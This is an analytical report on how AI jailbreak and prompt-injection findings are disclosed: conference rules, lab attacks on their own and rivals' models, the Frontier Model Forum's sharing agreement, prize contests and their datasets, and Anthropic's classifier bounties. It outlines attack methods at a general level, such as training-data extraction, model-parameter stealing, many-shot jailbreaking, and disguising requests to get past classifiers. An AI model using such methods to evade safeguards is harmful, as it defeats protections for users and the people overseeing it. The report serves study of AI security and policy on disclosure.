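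Fang and colleagues made their code public. In their impact statement, they acknowledge that the system could make misuse easier and call for "responsible deployment and release practices" without specifying any. They do not mention there whether they told developers about the results. The high success rates against particular models were new information that the developers of those models would have wanted, although Fang and colleagues could reasonably argue that the attacks were already public.

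The British institute's 2026 paper on classifiers withheld the most, but its researchers had the cooperation of both affected companies, which an independent researcher may lack. Practices therefore vary partly because researchers have different opportunities, and partly because there is no common standard for what an ethics statement should contain. Readers can usually find out what was withheld, but often not when the researchers told each developer or whether anyone fixed the weakness.

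### What conferences require

Academic conferences can set such a standard because researchers need publications for their careers. USENIX Security, a leading computer security conference, has had the most detailed rules. The main one, in its guidelines for 2025, is that researchers should tell the responsible party about a vulnerability as soon as they discover it, unless they can give convincing reasons to wait. If many organizations are affected, the guidelines suggest going through a coordinating body. The two largest machine learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, leave more to authors, as the NeurIPS handbook (2026) and ICML's *Research Ethics* show.

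| Conference | Telling developers | Sharing code and data |
|---|---|---|
| USENIX Security 2026 | Authors should report at once or justify a delay, and say whom they told and what happened | Required at submission, with an exception for attacks that people could misuse before defenses are in place |
| USENIX Security 2027 | The conference recommends an ethics appendix but no longer requires one | Required where possible; authors can keep risky material from the public |
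| NeurIPS 2026 | Authors should follow the system owner's disclosure procedures | Authors should give enough information for others to reproduce the results |
| ICML 2026 | No specific rule; authors should discuss risks and explain their decisions | Experiments should be reproducible |

The NeurIPS rule gives a lot of power to the company under attack. The company's procedures might delay publication only briefly, or they might include an NDA with no end date, which could keep the paper out of the conference altogether. If an attack works on three companies' models, the authors might have to follow three sets of procedures. The USENIX guidelines put users' interests first, so authors can argue for a different timetable even if the company objects.

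Enforcement varies too. In 2026, USENIX warned that it might reject papers whose authors had neither told anyone before submission nor given a convincing reason for waiting. It also warned that it might reject accepted papers whose authors withheld code or data without a satisfactory reason, according to its call for artifacts. NeurIPS can withdraw a paper after publication for a breach of its ethics code. But its ethics review is a second round, mainly for papers flagged by the ordinary reviewers, and the main program committee decides whether to accept them. ICML requires an impact statement but lets many authors use a stock sentence saying no consequence needs highlighting. Its ethics reviewers cannot reject a paper, though the program chairs can in extreme cases.

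USENIX has relaxed part of its policy. In its *Announcement and Preliminary Call for Papers* (2026), published in July for the 2027 conference, the organizers say that most established kinds of research should need little ethical analysis, and that they want to concentrate on new or substantial risks. Reviewers will still consider ethics and can reject a paper over it. But if fewer authors write an ethics appendix, it will be harder to find out which developers they told about their attacks.

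The same document partly addresses the problem of withheld code. Authors who consider their code too risky to publish should still give it to reviewers if they can, under the same confidentiality as the paper. Reviewers can then check the result without making the attack public. This depends on reviewers keeping the material safe, and it does not help scientists who want to build on the work later.

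All three conferences let authors post papers online before review is complete, so their rules often take effect too late to prevent a hasty release. Authors can ask USENIX to hold back an accepted paper until the conference opens. For a paper submitted in August 2025, that could have meant a delay of almost a year.

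## Labs that publish attacks on their own and rivals' models

AI companies also employ attack researchers, some of whom publish weaknesses in competitors' products as well as their employer's. A company that pays for this work may gain when a rival looks bad, but it also has a reason to want orderly disclosure, because the same attack might break its own product. Between November 2023 and April 2024, researchers at Google DeepMind, Anthropic and several universities published three attacks, each time giving developers more warning or more help than the companies had received in July 2023.

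### ChatGPT's training data, 2023

On July 11, 2023, about two weeks before the Carnegie Mellon attack came out, a team from Google DeepMind and five universities found a flaw in ChatGPT. They could make it stop responding in its usual manner and reproduce passages from its training data, the text it had learned from, which can include private information. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) reported in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* that they had recovered more than ten thousand passages for about $200, and estimated that a larger budget would produce over ten times as many. Until then, the model had seemed to have memorized almost none of its training data, probably because its training as a chat assistant kept the memorized text from appearing.

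The team reported the flaw to OpenAI on August 30 and waited 90 days before publishing, the same period that Google's Project Zero gave software vendors. The wait ended on November 28, and the paper appeared that month. The researchers had found the flaw seven weeks before reporting it, though at first they did not realize that the text came from the training data.

The embargo did not keep the method fully secret. In early August several other people independently found the same trick, and at least one of them posted it online, though they did not realize what the text was either. Anyone who read those posts could have used the method while OpenAI was working on the problem, so the embargo mainly kept secret what the method was good for.

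The attack worked on none of the other commercial models the team tested, so only OpenAI needed the 90 days. The researchers also shared their findings with the makers of the open-weight models in the study, including Meta's LLaMA. Zou and colleagues had not mentioned doing this.

Nasr and colleagues judged it safe to publish once the 90 days were over. But blocking the reported prompts does not remove the memorized text from the model, and another prompt may bring it out. The team warned developers not to use language models for privacy-sensitive purposes without "extreme safeguards." Two years later, *Bypassing Prompt Guards in Production with Controlled-Release Prompting* (2025) reported triggering the same kind of failure in Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, while OpenAI's GPT-5-mini resisted. The researchers did not try to extract training data, so the result doesn't establish that Gemini leaked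 any.

### Commercial interfaces, 2024

Eight of that paper's ten authors also worked on the next disclosure, *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, March 2024). It showed that a customer could work out some of a commercial model's parameters from the answers its interface returned. For under $20, the researchers recovered the whole final layer of two older OpenAI models. They saw no immediate practical use for a stolen layer, but nobody had previously extracted such exact information from a deployed language model.

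OpenAI approved the extraction beforehand and confirmed that the results were correct, and the team then deleted the data. One of the authors, Eric Wallace, had moved from Berkeley to OpenAI since the earlier paper. Nine of the fourteen authors worked at Google DeepMind, and Google's PaLM-2 was vulnerable too. But the team attacked only OpenAI's commercial models, because those were the only ones for which it could get permission in advance, so readers learned more about OpenAI's products than about Google's.

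This time the researchers told every service they knew to be vulnerable and sent advance copies to others that a variant might affect. Instead of setting a fixed deadline, they published after the affected companies had put defenses in place. OpenAI and Google both changed their interfaces to make the attack harder or more expensive. The changes had a drawback, since customers had legitimate uses for the features involved.

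Waiting to publish until the flaw was fixed worked in this case partly because the flaw was in the interface, which is ordinary software, so the companies could restrict a feature without retraining a model. Waiting was still risky, because a second group found the same vulnerability at about the same time.

The published paper described the full method and listed possible defenses. At OpenAI's request, it left out the sizes of the GPT-3.5 models, which the team had worked out. The researchers also chose not to extract the final layer of those models. They did publish the sizes of three older models that OpenAI had since retired. Carlini and colleagues probably withheld little of public value, because the omitted sizes would have interested competitors more than users, and other developers could protect their own interfaces without them.

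### Anthropic briefs its competitors

On April 2, 2024, Anthropic published *Many-shot jailbreaking*, which describes a jailbreak that exploits the very long inputs newer models accept. It worked on Anthropic's own models and on those of other companies. Anthropic said it had briefed other AI developers "in advance" and had already added protections to its own systems. It did not say how long the others had known, so users of competing models could not tell from this whether their developers had had enough time to respond.

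One of Anthropic's defenses checks and modifies a prompt before the model receives it. In one case this cut the attack's success rate from 61% to 2%, according to a statement quoted by DIGIT, a technology news site. Anthropic was still studying how much such defenses reduced its models' usefulness, and was watching for variations of the attack that might evade them. It hoped publication would encourage other developers to work on the problem. The scientific paper, *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus and colleagues, 2024), appeared at the NeurIPS conference months after the public warning.

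A developer that attacks its own model can fix a flaw before outsiders learn of it. It can also call researchers at competing companies who will recognize the problem and have the authority to act on it. University researchers did not have such contacts at every company, and independent researchers usually had none.

### The Frontier Model Forum agreement

These briefings depended on personal contacts until the companies formalized them. On March 28, 2025, the Frontier Model Forum, their industry association, announced that all of its members had signed an agreement to share information about dangers specific to the most advanced models. The Forum had spent the previous year working out the agreement's scope and legal protections with the companies' experts and lawyers. During that time, according to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, it helped notify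 researchers at other firms about several jailbreaks that Anthropic published.

The six signatories are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Participation is voluntary. The members can share three kinds of information:

- weaknesses in models, including jailbreaks and the material needed to reproduce them
- threats, such as signs that a particular group is trying to break into or manipulate a model
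- dangerous abilities, for example in CBRN weapons or cyberattacks

The agreement also limits how a company may use a competitor's information. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses, all tied to safety and security, such as testing models, improving safeguards and preparing for incidents. A company that learns of a rival's weakness is therefore not supposed to use it in a sales pitch. Without such limits, each firm's lawyers would have good reasons to refuse to share information. Competitors that exchange information also risk breaking antitrust law, and the Forum's director asked Congress for clearer guidance on this in *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026).

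The public knows little about how much the companies use the agreement. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, published in February 2026, reports that members had exchanged vulnerabilities and "jailbreak repositories," and that the association had used the arrangement to develop guidance and test data for prompts with both harmless and dangerous uses. In May the association said the first year had led to concrete improvements at member firms. Neither report says how many jailbreaks the members shared, how quickly, or what they fixed as a result. *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*, a contribution to an online forum, notes that the full text of the agreement isn't public either. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether anyone enforces it.

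Journalists have described the channel's use against model copying in the most detail. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported in April that the three companies were sharing signs that Chinese competitors were training models on American models' answers. Meserole treats copying as a safety problem because a copy can acquire a model's abilities without its safeguards, but it is also a commercial problem for the companies. Their cooperation is good evidence that the channel works when members have money at stake, but weaker evidence that they use it to report embarrassing jailbreaks of their own models.

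The agreement excludes SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), the Chinese developers, and all university and independent researchers. The Forum plans to try sharing with other developers of advanced models and is exploring what it could share with governments. Until then, six companies may get a warning about a jailbreak that works on everyone's models, while the others find out only when someone publishes it or uses it against them.

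### Twelve defenses tested again, 2025

In October 2025 researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind published a joint attack paper with colleagues from universities and smaller organizations. Two of its leaders, Milad Nasr and Nicholas Carlini, had worked together at Google DeepMind on both earlier disclosures. By then Nasr was at OpenAI and Carlini was at Anthropic. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that an AI system reads to make it act against its user's wishes.

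Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 defenses, adapting their attacks to each one and using a lot of computing power. They got past most of the defenses more than 90% of the time. Most of the 12 had originally looked nearly perfect, but their designers had usually tested them with fixed lists of old attacks or with automated attacks that weren't adapted to the new defense.

One defense, trained to resist injected instructions, let through 2% of attacks in the standard test and 96% in the new one. The new attacks beat Circuit Breakers, a defense that Zou and others had proposed in 2024, every time. They also beat Google's commercial filter, Model Armor, more than 90% of the time, so Google's researchers had published a poor result for a Google product. The most resistant of the four filters in the study failed 71% of the time.

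These figures are for a determined attacker with plenty of computing power. Nasr and colleagues tested whether someone could break each defense, not how difficult it was. They still considered filters useful for stopping unsophisticated attempts. They also warned against ranking the defenses by their scores, because the tests differed.

The researchers published their methods and shortened examples of successful prompts. They acknowledged that people could misuse the attack program but thought not publishing would be more dangerous, because developers would keep relying on defenses that only appeared to work. In their ethics statement, they mention contacting the companies whose models they used in a related contest, but they don't mention an embargo or any warning to the designers of the 12 defenses. That omission is harder to justify for the commercial filters, which customers were relying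 on at the time, than for a research prototype with few users, where a warning would have protected hardly anyone.

The study tested Google's filter but no safeguards made by OpenAI or Anthropic. It gave strong evidence against the usual way of testing defenses, but much less evidence about how well the protections on ChatGPT or Claude would withstand the same attacks.

### Should labs decide what the public learns?

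Labs have advantages over outsiders in attacking their own models. Their researchers can examine a model's internals, send it any number of prompts without losing their accounts, and attack it again after each repair. Outsiders often need a lab's help to confirm a result, as Carlini and colleagues needed OpenAI's. Only the developer can change a closed model, so some of its staff have to understand an attack no matter who finds it.

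Labs may still miss attacks worth finding. In a subset of the 2025 tests, automated attacks succeeded in 69% of cases, while human contestants, working with limited information, together succeeded in all of them. More than 500 people entered that contest, more than most companies could assign to one problem. Nasr and colleagues advised labs to keep using human attackers and to tell those attackers how the defenses work. They also asked academics to make it easy for others to test attacks on their defenses.

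The companies' control over publication is a more serious problem. A lab can publish a jailbreak it has fixed and keep quiet about one it cannot fix, so an outsider who reads only the published papers will overestimate how well labs fix jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that developers like to advertise how well their models withstand attack, which gives them a motive to play down successful jailbreaks. They also cite legal scholars who warned in 2024 that developers might avoid documenting risks because the records could help people sue them.

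Competition corrects some of this. OpenAI had little reason to announce that ChatGPT could reveal its training data, so researchers at a rival did, on a date they chose. But companies can also pass on what they know about another firm's model without publishing it, as Amazon did with an Anthropic model in 2026. The more they share such findings privately, the less the public can count on rivals to expose one another. Private sharing still protects users if the recipients act on it, so it mainly hurts the customers, governments and other researchers who need to judge the companies.

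Some independent evidence suggests that sharing has not brought all members up to the same standard. In July 2026 FAR.AI tested four companies' models under identical conditions and published the results in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). The safeguards of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol held, while those of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5 each cost under $300 to break. SpaceXAI had no access to the Forum's channel, but Google had been a party to the agreement for sixteen months. Google may have received useful warnings and decided that acting on them wasn't worthwhile, or the others may not have shared the defenses that mattered. Outsiders can't tell which, because the Forum doesn't publish the information they would need.

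The companies are now developing common standards themselves. In November 2026 the Forum proposed a scale for rating jailbreaks by how much dangerous ability they unlock, how widely they work and how easy they are to use (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*). Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also plan a safety standards body without government oversight, which they hope to launch by early 2027 (The Information, *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*). A common scale would make companies' ratings easier to compare, but a company could still underrate a flaw in its own model if nobody else checked.

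Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the Forum to publish how much its members use the agreement. The Forum could release a yearly count of the jailbreaks shared and how long each company took to fix them, without revealing prompts or methods that would help attackers. Outsiders could then compare the companies' repairs with their promises.

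## Prize contests and what happens to their data

In a prize contest, hundreds or thousands of people attack the same models for a few days or weeks, and the sponsors pay those who do best. The sponsors often include the companies that made the models. Afterward the organizer has a large collection of working attacks and must decide who may see it.

### How a sponsored contest works

From March 8 to April 6, 2025, the AI security company Gray Swan ran a contest in which people attacked AI agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks for people. Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, helped develop the 2023 Carnegie Mellon attack. Britain's AISI was the main sponsor, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other labs added to the prize fund. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), a paper by researchers at Gray Swan and AISI, reports that some 62,000 of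 about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models succeeded.

The organizers wrote 44 scenarios, each with a simulated agent and a forbidden act that entrants tried to make it perform. They code-named the models after stars and constellations so that entrants could not favor or avoid a particular company. An automated judge made a quick first decision on each attack. Entrants could appeal to AISI, a government institute, whose staff reviewed disputed cases by hand. AISI, rather than the companies whose models were attacked, made the final decision.

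According to Gray Swan (2025), 161 people won money. Some prizes rewarded the total number of successes, and others rewarded speed or the first success against a particular model.

The labs could still limit what the public learned. Gray Swan left seven models anonymous in its first ranking, in May 2025, at their developers' request. None of the 15 models it named was Google's, although Google DeepMind co-sponsored the contest and had models in it. The full paper, published in July, however, reported results for several Google models.

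### How the contests compare

In August 2023, eight AI developers supplied models for a public exercise at DEF CON, an annual hacker convention in Las Vegas. They included Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, according to Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*. Writing for the White House, Mislove (2023) called it the first public event of its kind in *Red Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks*. Entrants had 50 minutes for 21 tasks and competed for a graphics card, according to *Defcon Contest Highlights AI Security*. The tasks covered much more than jailbreaks. ITPro Today's *Hackers Competed to Uncover AI Chatbots' Weaknesses* reports that entrants did best at getting chatbots to produce faulty math.

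HackAPrompt, also in 2023, had 13 sponsors, including OpenAI and Scale AI. Entrants had to make a model print a set phrase or reveal a hidden key (Schulhoff, Pinto and colleagues, 2023, *Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt*). A program could check this, and nobody had to produce anything dangerous.

CSET's *Revisiting AI Red Teaming* describes the 2024 exercise at DEF CON as "less flashy and more procedural." Entrants attacked a single model, OLMo, from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI, and had to write reports showing that it systematically failed to behave as documented. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) presents the event as a practical test of the broader definition of a flaw that Cattell and colleagues had proposed.

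In August 2025, OpenAI offered $500,000 for flaws in gpt-oss-20b, the smaller of two open-weight models it released that day, according to Infosecurity Magazine. The contest ran on Kaggle, a platform for data science competitions. MCML's *Top 20 in OpenAI's Red-Teaming Challenge* (2025) reports more than 5,900 participants but only about 600 in the ranking. Entrants could run the model on their own computers, so there is no count of their attempts.

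| Contest | Backers | Prize fund | Entrants | Attempts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DEF CON 2023 (Business Wire, ITPro Today) | White House, AI companies | A graphics card | 2,244 | 17,469 conversations, 2,702 entries for judging | 76% of entries on faulty math, 45% on legal misinformation |
| HackAPrompt 2023 (Schulhoff and colleagues) | 13 sponsors | $37,500 | Over 2,800 | Over 600,000 prompts | 7.7% in practice, 83.2% of final entries |
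| DEF CON 2024 (McGregor and colleagues) | AI Village, Allen Institute and others | $10,000, of which $7,400 paid | 495 | 200 reports | No rate published |
| Agent contest 2025 (Gray Swan) | AISI and AI labs | $171,800 | Almost 2,000 | 1.8 million | 1.5% to 6.5% of chats, depending on the model |
| Kaggle 2025 (MCML) | OpenAI | $500,000 | Over 5,900 | Unknown | No common rate |

The contests' success rates measure different things. HackAPrompt's final entries did much better than its practice prompts because people mostly submitted what had already worked. A rate per chat, like Gray Swan's, depends on how many failed attempts entrants made. These rates are useful for comparing models within a contest, but not for comparing contests.

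Gray Swan now holds contests regularly. In late 2025 it ran a prompt injection contest with a $40,000 prize fund, in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, report 8,648 successes, with success rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The company repeated the contest several times in 2026.

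Gray Swan relaunched its contest platform in October 2026 with $300,000 in prizes (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*). The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, describes a three-week contest, probably part of the same relaunch, in which contestants attack agents as customers use them. The report calls the contest the "largest and most realistic AI red-teaming challenge to date." Reflection is a co-sponsor, and OpenAI's Kaggle fund was larger, but attacks on real products should be more informative than attacks on simulations.

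### Who gets the attacks

HackAPrompt's organizers published all the prompts they collected. They told sponsors before the contest that they would do this, and they gave companies no period of private access. They argued that working jailbreaks were already easy to find online, that the data contained nothing harmful in itself, and that publication would make companies more careful about where they used language models. These were reasonable arguments in 2023. But Schulhoff and colleagues also write that someone who can force a model to print an arbitrary phrase may be able to make it produce harmful text. The methods may therefore not have been safe to publish, even though the phrase contestants made the models print was harmless.

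The raw data from DEF CON 2024 is public too, in AI Village's *Generative Red Team 2 Dataset*. McGregor and colleagues left open what organizers should disclose and when. The organizers of the 2023 exercise made their data only semi-public and showed their report to government, corporate and civil society partners before releasing it, according to OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge*.

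OpenAI's Kaggle contest required teams to upload their findings as datasets on the platform, according to TheJoAI's *Red-Teaming Challenge*. ndurner notes in *Safety evaluation competition on OpenAI gpt-oss concluded* that the winners' reports are public. Because the model was open-weight, an embargo on the findings would have done little for people who had already downloaded it, but it might have helped users of other models on which the same methods worked.

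Gray Swan reserves most attacks for its partners. In 2025 the co-sponsoring labs received the full set, which they could use to test their next models, while the public got the results and a few examples. The organizers also selected 4,700 attacks for a private benchmark, partly to stop developers from tuning models to known attacks. Gray Swan sells security services, so it assured entrants on its contest page, *Agent Red Teaming*, that it did not train its own defenses on their attacks. It does use contest attacks to test models for its public *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which draws on 19 contests.

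The prompt injection contest shared its data more narrowly. Each participating lab received the attacks on its own models and on open-weight models. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), received everything. Dziemian and colleagues published the test environment and 95 attacks that worked on Alibaba's open-weight Qwen model but on no closed model.

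These terms protect closed models by limiting who sees the attacks on them, but they also keep other developers from learning about attacks that may work on their own models. The attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, worked on each of the other models between 44% and 81% of the time. Other labs therefore had the most to learn from these attacks, but the contest's terms did not give them access.

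MLCommons, a consortium of companies and universities, used a hidden test set for the jailbreak benchmark it published in October 2026. It collected known attacks from research papers, practitioners and community submissions instead of holding a contest. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open-weight models on 264 hazardous requests, first as originally written and then rewritten with jailbreaks. The share of unsafe answers rose from 11.08% to 18.65%.

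Maple and colleagues withheld the prompts, the code and the names of the specific attacks. They wanted to avoid helping attackers and to stop developers from training models on the test, which could raise scores without making the models safer. Since the attacks were already in circulation, secrecy probably protects the test more than it protects the public. JailbreakBench had already published its prompts.

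Approved auditors and researchers can examine the full MLCommons records. So far a member organization has reviewed the attack programs, which is a weaker check than a review by an outsider. Access to the records matters because three of the larger models gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than without one, and the reason is unclear. The models may have resisted the attacks or failed to understand the rewritten requests, or the automated judge may have been wrong. MLCommons withheld each model's results for individual kinds of harm because the judge made too many errors to support such detailed claims.

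| Release choice | Examples | What outsiders can do | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full public dataset | HackAPrompt, DEF CON 2024 | Study and reuse every attack | Attackers can too, and developers can train to the test |
| Findings public, most attacks reserved | Gray Swan's contests | Compare how well models resisted | Other developers miss attacks that may work on their models |
| Hidden test set | MLCommons | Read the method and scores; approved reviewers can see more | Most readers have to trust the organizer |

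### Do contests cover more ground than hired teams?

Gray Swan argues that large public contests reveal weaknesses that internal testing often misses. The best support comes from entrants whose unusual interests led them to tests that a team of security specialists might not have thought of. At DEF CON 2023, Carlos Moreno looked at how students in Oklahoma could use chatbots to navigate conflicts over the teaching of history, according to CyberScoop's *Fifty minutes to hack ChatGPT*. In 2024, a policy researcher noticed that OLMo's documentation seemed to allow the model to be used for legal advice, and showed that its advice was sometimes wrong. The Allen Institute changed the documentation to exclude that use.

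Most entrants had a narrower focus, and the vast majority of reports in 2024 concerned OLMo's content filter. McGregor and colleagues thought they could judge them all partly because the hackers had such similar experience. In the prompt injection contest, a small number of skilled people had a disproportionate effect on the results. Dziemian and colleagues identified five families of attacks that worked across several models and scenarios, and in four of them a single person had written every attack.

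A contest may therefore be most useful for finding a few exceptional attackers. In 2025, Gray Swan and AISI offered the ten best entrants fast-tracked job interviews, so some may since have joined hired teams.

Contests also supply attackers who adapt to a model's defenses. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* considers such adaptation especially valuable for models that already resist known attacks. But a hired team can adapt too, and it can examine a product before release and in its real setting. *Lessons from Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel et al., 2024), which draws on the work of Microsoft's own team, advises testers to begin with what a system can do and where people use it, but contest entrants usually see only the scenarios the organizer prepared.

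None of these contests included a hired team working on the same models for the same number of hours. The 2025 study of 12 defenses found that contestants succeeded where automated attacks failed, but it compared people with programs. It is plausible that contests provide broader coverage than hired teams, especially for problems outside computer security, but nobody has tested this properly.

### Easy, countable successes

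Critics object that contests reward whatever is quickest to produce and simplest to count. This happened at DEF CON 2024, where the organizers offered $500 for evidence of a systematic failure and added a $50 prize for an interesting single prompt. Entrants began mass-producing jailbreaks to collect the $50 prize, and at the end of the first day the organizers stopped paying it for jailbreaks.

The small prizes had some value, though. One security engineer who had relied on them was frustrated by the change, but he went on to demonstrate broader failures and earned $2,350 in all. McGregor and colleagues believe he would have given up without the early payments, and they recommend keeping small rewards but limiting them.

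HackAPrompt's scoring also strongly affected which models people attacked. Entrants tried about 277,000 practice prompts on ChatGPT, which earned double points, and 228,000 on a model with its own $2,000 prize. They tried only 56,000 on GPT-3, the default choice, which the organizers had expected to be the most popular target.

Gray Swan's 2025 ranking counted unique successes, which discouraged people from repeating the same one. The top five entrants all finished with 924, probably because they had run out of new combinations of model and scenario. Gray Swan ranked those five by speed. The contest collected test data cheaply, at less than $3 in prizes per successful attack, but the overall ranking gave no extra credit for more dangerous or original attacks.

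OpenAI's Kaggle rules dealt with the objection better. Each team could submit at most five distinct issues. Weedon (2025) notes in *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals* that the contest rewarded "novel" vulnerabilities. Ten winners received $50,000 each, so one original finding could be worth more than hundreds of routine ones. But judging originality takes expert time, and McGregor and colleagues likened each of their 200 reports to a small peer review. Such reports also don't provide a success rate for comparing models, so sponsors who want both new kinds of attack and comparable scores need to pay for them separately.

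## Lab bounties for jailbreaks under confidentiality agreements

Anthropic and OpenAI run the two main bug bounties for jailbreaks. Both companies look for universal jailbreaks that would help someone make CBRN weapons, and both now require participants to sign an NDA. The company chooses the participants, writes the questions, grades the answers and decides what finders may say afterward, whereas the organizer of a prize contest usually publishes at least the results.

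### Anthropic's first round, 2024

Anthropic opened its program in August 2024 and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. Participants tested safeguards Anthropic had not yet released, and HackerOne, which runs bug bounties for other firms, handled the reports. Anthropic explained in *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program* that it would start by invitation so it could respond to reports promptly, and that it planned to open the program more widely later.

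About 800 people applied, and Anthropic had one of its models score most applications for effort, skill and ethics. Anthropic invited 405 people, and 183 actively participated (Sharma, Tong et al., *Constitutional Classifiers*, 2025).

Sharma and colleagues define a universal jailbreak as a method that reliably gets past safeguards on the vast majority of requests in a subject and produces detailed, specific harmful information. They chose this target because an attack that worked on only one question would be of little use to someone without scientific training, who would need help with many steps of making a weapon and could not tell good instructions from bad ones.

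Participants received ten questions and had to get detailed answers to all of them with a single approach. To grade the answers, Anthropic asked a model without safeguards each question and listed the key facts in its replies. Another model then counted how many of those facts appeared in the participant's answer. An answer passed if its score was at least half the unprotected model's average. Participants learned which answers had passed, but not their scores, and for most of the program they could resubmit a report once. The reward rose with the number of questions answered.

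Nobody answered all ten. Anthropic received 113 reports and paid $95,000, including almost $3,000 for completing surveys about working hours. It estimated the total effort at 4,720 hours, with a plausible range of about 3,200 to 7,400. By the central estimate, the rewards averaged about $20 an hour. The prototype was too strict to sell because it would have refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Anthropic's chat service.

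Participants found weaknesses in the grading as well as in the safeguards. Many of the highest-scoring answers contained the right key facts but would have been much less useful to a weapon maker than the unprotected model's answers. Sharma and colleagues concluded that attackers go for the weakest part of a system, which in this case was the grading. One report seemed at first to contain a universal jailbreak, but the attack had worked because a software error let some text through after the classifier had flagged it. Anthropic did not count this as a failure of the classifier, although the error would have helped a real attacker just as much.

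### The public test of February 2025

On February 3, 2025, Anthropic put a newer version of its classifiers online and invited anyone to attack it for a week. The challenge had eight levels, each with a question about chemical weapons. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 13,960 people tried it. The company based its main figures on the 339 who answered at least one question. They had more than 300,000 chats with the model and spent about 3,700 hours on the test.

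Anthropic offered no prize at first. Two days into the test, it offered $10,000 to the first person to clear all eight levels and $20,000 to the first to do so with a universal jailbreak.

The safeguards held for five days. On the last two days, four entrants cleared every level, mostly by disguising requests or answers so that the classifiers did not recognize them. Anthropic judged that only one of the four, a two-person team, had found a universal jailbreak. It called another attack borderline, partly because the attacker had supplied pieces of one answer and adapted the method considerably for some questions. Anthropic paid both advertised prizes and gave the other two entrants $25,000 between them, a total of $55,000.

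Anthropic also checked its automated grader, which had refused to judge about 1% of submissions overall and 10% on one question. Anthropic estimated that regrading would have changed the results of 0.26% of all submissions. It regraded the answers of two people who had cleared seven levels but not the eighth, and neither became a winner.

The test was easier than a real attack in some ways. Participants learned from the grader almost immediately whether an answer was good enough, whereas someone trying to make a weapon would have to try the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although it would normally investigate people who kept triggering them. But participants had only seven days, and a determined attacker could take much longer.

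Three days after the test ended, Anthropic published the results and a general description of the successful attacks. It later named the winners. One of them, Salia Asanova, praised the "high return on investment for collaborative efforts" in HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*. Much more is public about this test than about most rounds of either bounty.

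### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic promised to use the results in later versions. In May 2025, it opened a new invitation-only round with rewards of up to $25,000 for attacks on updated classifiers that guarded Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic, 2025). When that round ended, Anthropic moved the participants to a program for its new model, Claude Opus 4.

Anthropic later made a larger change. The system tested in 2024 had one classifier for requests and another for answers, and some attacks produced answers that looked harmless when checked without the request. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic replaced the separate classifiers with one that reads the answer together with the request. The public test had already revealed weaknesses of this kind, so it probably contributed to the redesign. But Cunningham and colleagues attribute the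 discovery only to "additional testing," so readers cannot trace the redesign to a particular report.

Anthropic then reduced the compute needed by adding a lightweight first check, which passes only suspicious exchanges to the stronger classifier. The table shows how four successive versions did in human red teaming. An attack counts as serious if it got passing answers to at least six of the eight questions.

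| Version | Red-teaming requests | Serious attacks | Attacks that answered all eight questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checks of request and answer | 695,000 | 13 | 4 |
| One classifier for both | 226,000 | 2 | 1 |
| First two-stage version | 569,000 | 5 | 0 |
| Production version | 198,000 | 1 | 0 |

Four attacks on the first version got answers to every question, and their finders estimated that the attacks took an average of 27 hours to develop. That version guarded Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the attacks probably came from the May 2025 round. Anthropic published these figures in January 2026.

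The production version also refused only 0.05% of real traffic and needed about 3.5% as much extra computing as the first version. It was clearly more practical, but there is less evidence that it was more secure. At the first version's rate, testers would have found three or four serious attacks in 198,000 requests, and they found one. Some of that improvement could be luck because the numbers are so small, and Anthropic also changed the reward rules and half of the questions between rounds.

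Experts outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks in the first two-stage version, where participants had found none, but only with automated tools and substantial effort. A bounty round that ends without a winner therefore shows that a system resisted those participants for that long, and a better-equipped attacker may still get through.

Anthropic also raised the maximum reward to $35,000, with more money for universal attacks and less for narrower ones. Participants earned a small bonus for each especially detailed answer. Anthropic gave them practice questions with the lists of key facts used to grade the answers, and found that this improved the reports.

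### OpenAI's biology program

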